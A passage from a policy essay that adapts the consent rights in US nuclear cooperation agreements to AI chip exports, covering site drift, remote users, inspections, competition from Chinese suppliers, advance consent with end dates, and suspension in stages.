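The middle course looks best in this example because officials would spend most of their time on the Chinese purchase and the unusual sale. Under advance consent, they would learn of the purchase only if the agreement required a notice, and would then have to decide whether it was serious enough to suspend consent.

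#### Growth in small steps

Chavez worries about what he calls "drift", in which a site outgrows its original approval through a series of small changes. Suppose a site with 100,000 H200s adds 8,000 chips a year, each three times as powerful as an H200. After five years it has 140,000 chips, an increase of 40 per cent, but its computing power has more than doubled, to the equivalent of 220,000 H200s.

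Every addition would need an export licence under all three systems, but an official who reviews only 8,000 chips at a time may never consider whether the whole site is still acceptable. The agreement could solve this by requiring a new review when the site passes a fixed total, such as 150,000 H200 equivalents. In the example, the third addition would trigger that review.

### What an agreement would add

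The biggest gain would be a promise from the partner's government, which would then have a reason to outlaw unlicensed resale and help American investigators. The promise would also cover every company in the country, while the Microsoft contract covers only G42's work with Microsoft.

A chip agreement could also protect buyers. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that a draft American rule on chip exports would have given the Trump administration "ample leverage" to negotiate investments in the United States. The American Bazaar reported that Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, was concerned that the administration would use the licences to bargain with allies rather than for security. A chip agreement could forbid refusals for commercial advantage, as the Euratom agreement does for changes to the list of approved destinations.

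Buyers would also know the conditions before they spent billions of dollars on a site. Soliman wants the Commerce Department to publish the security requirements it set for G42 and Humain, so that other companies can plan for them. The United States publishes its 123 agreements, apart from a few confidential lists and letters, and could do the same for chip agreements.

Trusted partners could have a faster procedure. The diffusion rule would have let companies from the United States and 18 close allies apply for one authorisation to build data centres in most of the world, instead of a licence for each shipment. They would have had to account for their chips twice a year and accept inspections. Chavez suggests going further by having close allies help set the security standards and share enforcement.

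Because chips age quickly, the United States would also have more regular influence than it has over nuclear fuel. A data centre that replaces its 100,000 chips over five years needs about 20,000 a year. The New Lines Institute suggests that the number of suspected diversions should affect how many chips the Emirates can buy later. Officials could then respond to a minor breach by reducing a shipment, without ending the agreement. But the old chips would keep working, so a country that already had enough could ignore the threat of smaller shipments for a few years.

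### Objections to the model

#### Too many chips and too many owners

The Energy Department reviews a modest number of nuclear requests, while data centres buy chips by the hundred thousand. Chip officials could limit the number of reviews by approving a whole batch or data centre at once, as nuclear officials do when they approve a shipment or a plant rather than each fuel pellet. The draft US rule that the administration withdrew in March 2026 would have worked similarly. According to Fudan University, projects with more than 1,000 chips would probably have needed US government approval before anyone could apply for an export licence.

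A threshold would still miss small sales. Fifty sales of 900 chips each would move 45,000 chips without any sale reaching 1,000. A yearly limit for each seller would help, but not against a smuggler who keeps setting up new companies. For small batches, consent rights would add little to ordinary export controls and police work.

Private ownership is a weaker objection. Many of the utilities that asked to reprocess American fuel were private companies too, and their governments controlled them through national law. The difference is that governments already license nuclear plants, know where they are and employ people to regulate them, whereas many partner countries would need a new law requiring large data centres to register and report who their tenants are.

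#### Remote users

Nuclear agreements require consent for reprocessing within the recipient country as well as for retransfer, and a chip agreement could similarly require consent for large remote customers. A rule that covered only resale would miss foreign companies that use chips remotely. Avellar and Grunewald note that the Bureau can already attach limits on cloud customers to an export licence.

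The partner's government could enforce such limits more easily than American officials, because it can demand company records. But it could not easily discover that a local tenant was secretly working for someone abroad, and it might not want to if the tenant paid well. Consent rights make the most difference when the partner shares the American concern.

#### No treaty and no inspectors

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections and in return expect help with peaceful nuclear technology. No treaty offers countries a similar exchange for AI chips. A partner might see consent rights over chips as a way to keep the United States ahead. Hatz describes an argument that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, for much the same reason.

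The United States could offer more in return, such as a guaranteed supply of chips or the subsidised access to AI models that O'Keefe suggests. It also does not have to wait for a treaty, since it signed its first 123 agreements in the 1950s, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belfield adds that the IAEA's early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that its model agreement on inspections came 13 years after the agency was founded.

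Technology might replace some inspections. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes hardware that could let buyers prove they are keeping to their licence conditions. Honest operators would have a good reason to use it, because they lose business when American officials distrust their whole region. G42 is developing its own assurance framework for Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. With any such system, someone would still have to check that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

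Inspectors would be the hardest part of the nuclear system to replace. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chip export controls depend on officials being able to verify who uses the chips and for what, but provide no way to do so. A consent right has the same weakness. A chip agreement should therefore include American or joint inspections from the start, as the 2010 arrangement with India does for physical security.

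#### Other suppliers

Strict terms could drive buyers to Chinese chips. In January 2025, Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, told ChinaTalk that nobody had found a large data centre outside China running on Chinese-made chips. But CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* argues that Chinese manufacturers are quickly adding capacity and will probably soon compete with American companies around the world. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also warns that badly designed controls could make buyers trust American technology less.

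American negotiators have faced this problem in nuclear trade. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) acknowledges that less scrupulous competitors weaken the American position, but argues that an agreement with the minimum legal protections is better than none. The same might be true of a modest chip agreement. Buyers would also have to rewrite much of their software to switch to Chinese chips, so many would probably accept reasonable conditions to stay with Nvidia.

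But consent rights over chips would not give the United States the lasting control it has over nuclear material, which stays useful for decades. If Chinese chips became as good as American ones, American rights over a partner's chips would lose most of their value in about five years, once the old chips were worn out or obsolete. The United States therefore has more to gain from an agreement now than after competitors catch up.

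#### Harm without diversion

A government cannot make a bomb from civil plutonium without diverting it from peaceful use. But an approved tenant could do harm with approved AI chips, for example by training a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks, and the partner's own government could use the chips for mass surveillance. Neither would require moving or reselling the chips, so inspectors would still find them all in the approved building.

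This objection also undermines any direct copy of the timely warning test, because there may be no diversion to detect. A company might finish training a dangerous model before anyone knew what it could do, and start using it the same day.

The best reply is to make consent depend on how the tenant will handle the risk. Before a very large training run, for example, a developer might have to show that it would protect the model's weights and test it for dangerous abilities. O'Keefe's plan would have each member country set such rules for its own developers, which seems more realistic than asking American officials to judge every project. The officials could approve each country's rules once and then check that its regulators were applying them.

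That would not help if the partner's government was itself the danger. Chavez warns that a country's use of AI can move away from American expectations even if no technology leaks. The United States would have to consider this risk before selling the chips, because it could do little afterwards.

### Would advance consent make the controls meaningless?

GAO thought advance consent made Japan's promises meaningless, and advance consent for chips could fail much faster. Thirty years is six five-year generations of chips, and nobody in 2026 could predict what a data centre would be able to do in 2056.

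The damage could also spread from one partner to another, as Greenberg thinks it did after the Nordic agreements. If Saudi Arabia got advance consent for large foreign tenants, the Emirates would ask for it too.

Chip buyers keep needing new hardware, so even under a generous advance consent, the United States could refuse the next licence without first declaring an emergency. Advance consent is therefore less dangerous for chips than for plutonium, provided the agreement does not also promise the buyer a fixed supply.

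Advance consent would still be useful for low-risk decisions, such as renting chips to a local hospital or selling old ones to a close ally. Three kinds of clause could keep it from becoming a permanent exemption.

#### An end date

The consent could expire after three years unless both governments renewed it, whereas the Euratom agreement renews automatically. The partner would then have to ask for renewal, and American officials could require better security or more information before agreeing.

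The agreement would also have to say what happens to existing tenants if the governments do not renew. If every contract ended immediately, the disruption would be so great that the United States would probably renew no matter what the partner had done. A better clause would let tenants finish their current contracts but require case-by-case consent for new ones.

#### Regular reviews

The two governments could revise the computing threshold every year. By Egan's figure, the computing needed for a given ability falls by about 65 per cent a year, so the threshold would have to fall just as fast to keep catching the same models. The rules would then cover more and more companies, many of them harmless. Similar models might eventually be free to download, and controlling new ones would then achieve very little. The reviewers would therefore have to ask which abilities still justified a check.

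Fixed waiting periods can make this harder. A June 2026 amendment on the House Rules Committee's website would let the Commerce Department change the technical definition of a controlled chip, but only starting 24 months after the department sends Congress a national AI strategy. In that time, the computing needed for the same ability would fall to one-eighth of its starting level.

The reviews should also cover the partner's record. The partner could report how many chips each large site had, who its main tenants were and how many chips it had resold. If the reports went to Congress, its members could question officials before the consent came up for renewal. Congress already wants a larger role in chip exports to adversaries. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let it block such sales much as it can block arms sales, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026,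 according to Lawfare.

#### Suspension in small steps

The suspension clauses for Japan and Euratom are meant for emergencies. A chip agreement could allow smaller steps for specific breaches. For example:

1. If an operator cannot account for 1 per cent of its chips, it may not take on new large tenants.
2. If it has not found them after 60 days, the United States stops shipments to that operator.
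3. If the partner's government refuses an inspection, the United States suspends advance consent for the whole country.

In the 100,000-chip data centre, 1,000 missing chips would trigger the first step. The operator could keep serving its existing customers while it looked for the chips, so American officials would have less reason to ignore the problem.

Chips already delivered would keep working after a suspension, but the United States could put more pressure on the operator by also stopping its software support. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that violators could lose access to firmware updates, which fix faults in a chip's basic software. This could leave hospitals and other innocent customers with insecure systems, so it should come only after the other measures have failed.

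The partner would want limits on these powers too. It could reasonably ask for published evidence, a short period to correct mistakes and a quick ruling from an arbitrator if the two governments disagreed. The operator's banks would probably ask for the same, because they would be lending billions of dollars to a business that needed American permission to accept its largest customers.
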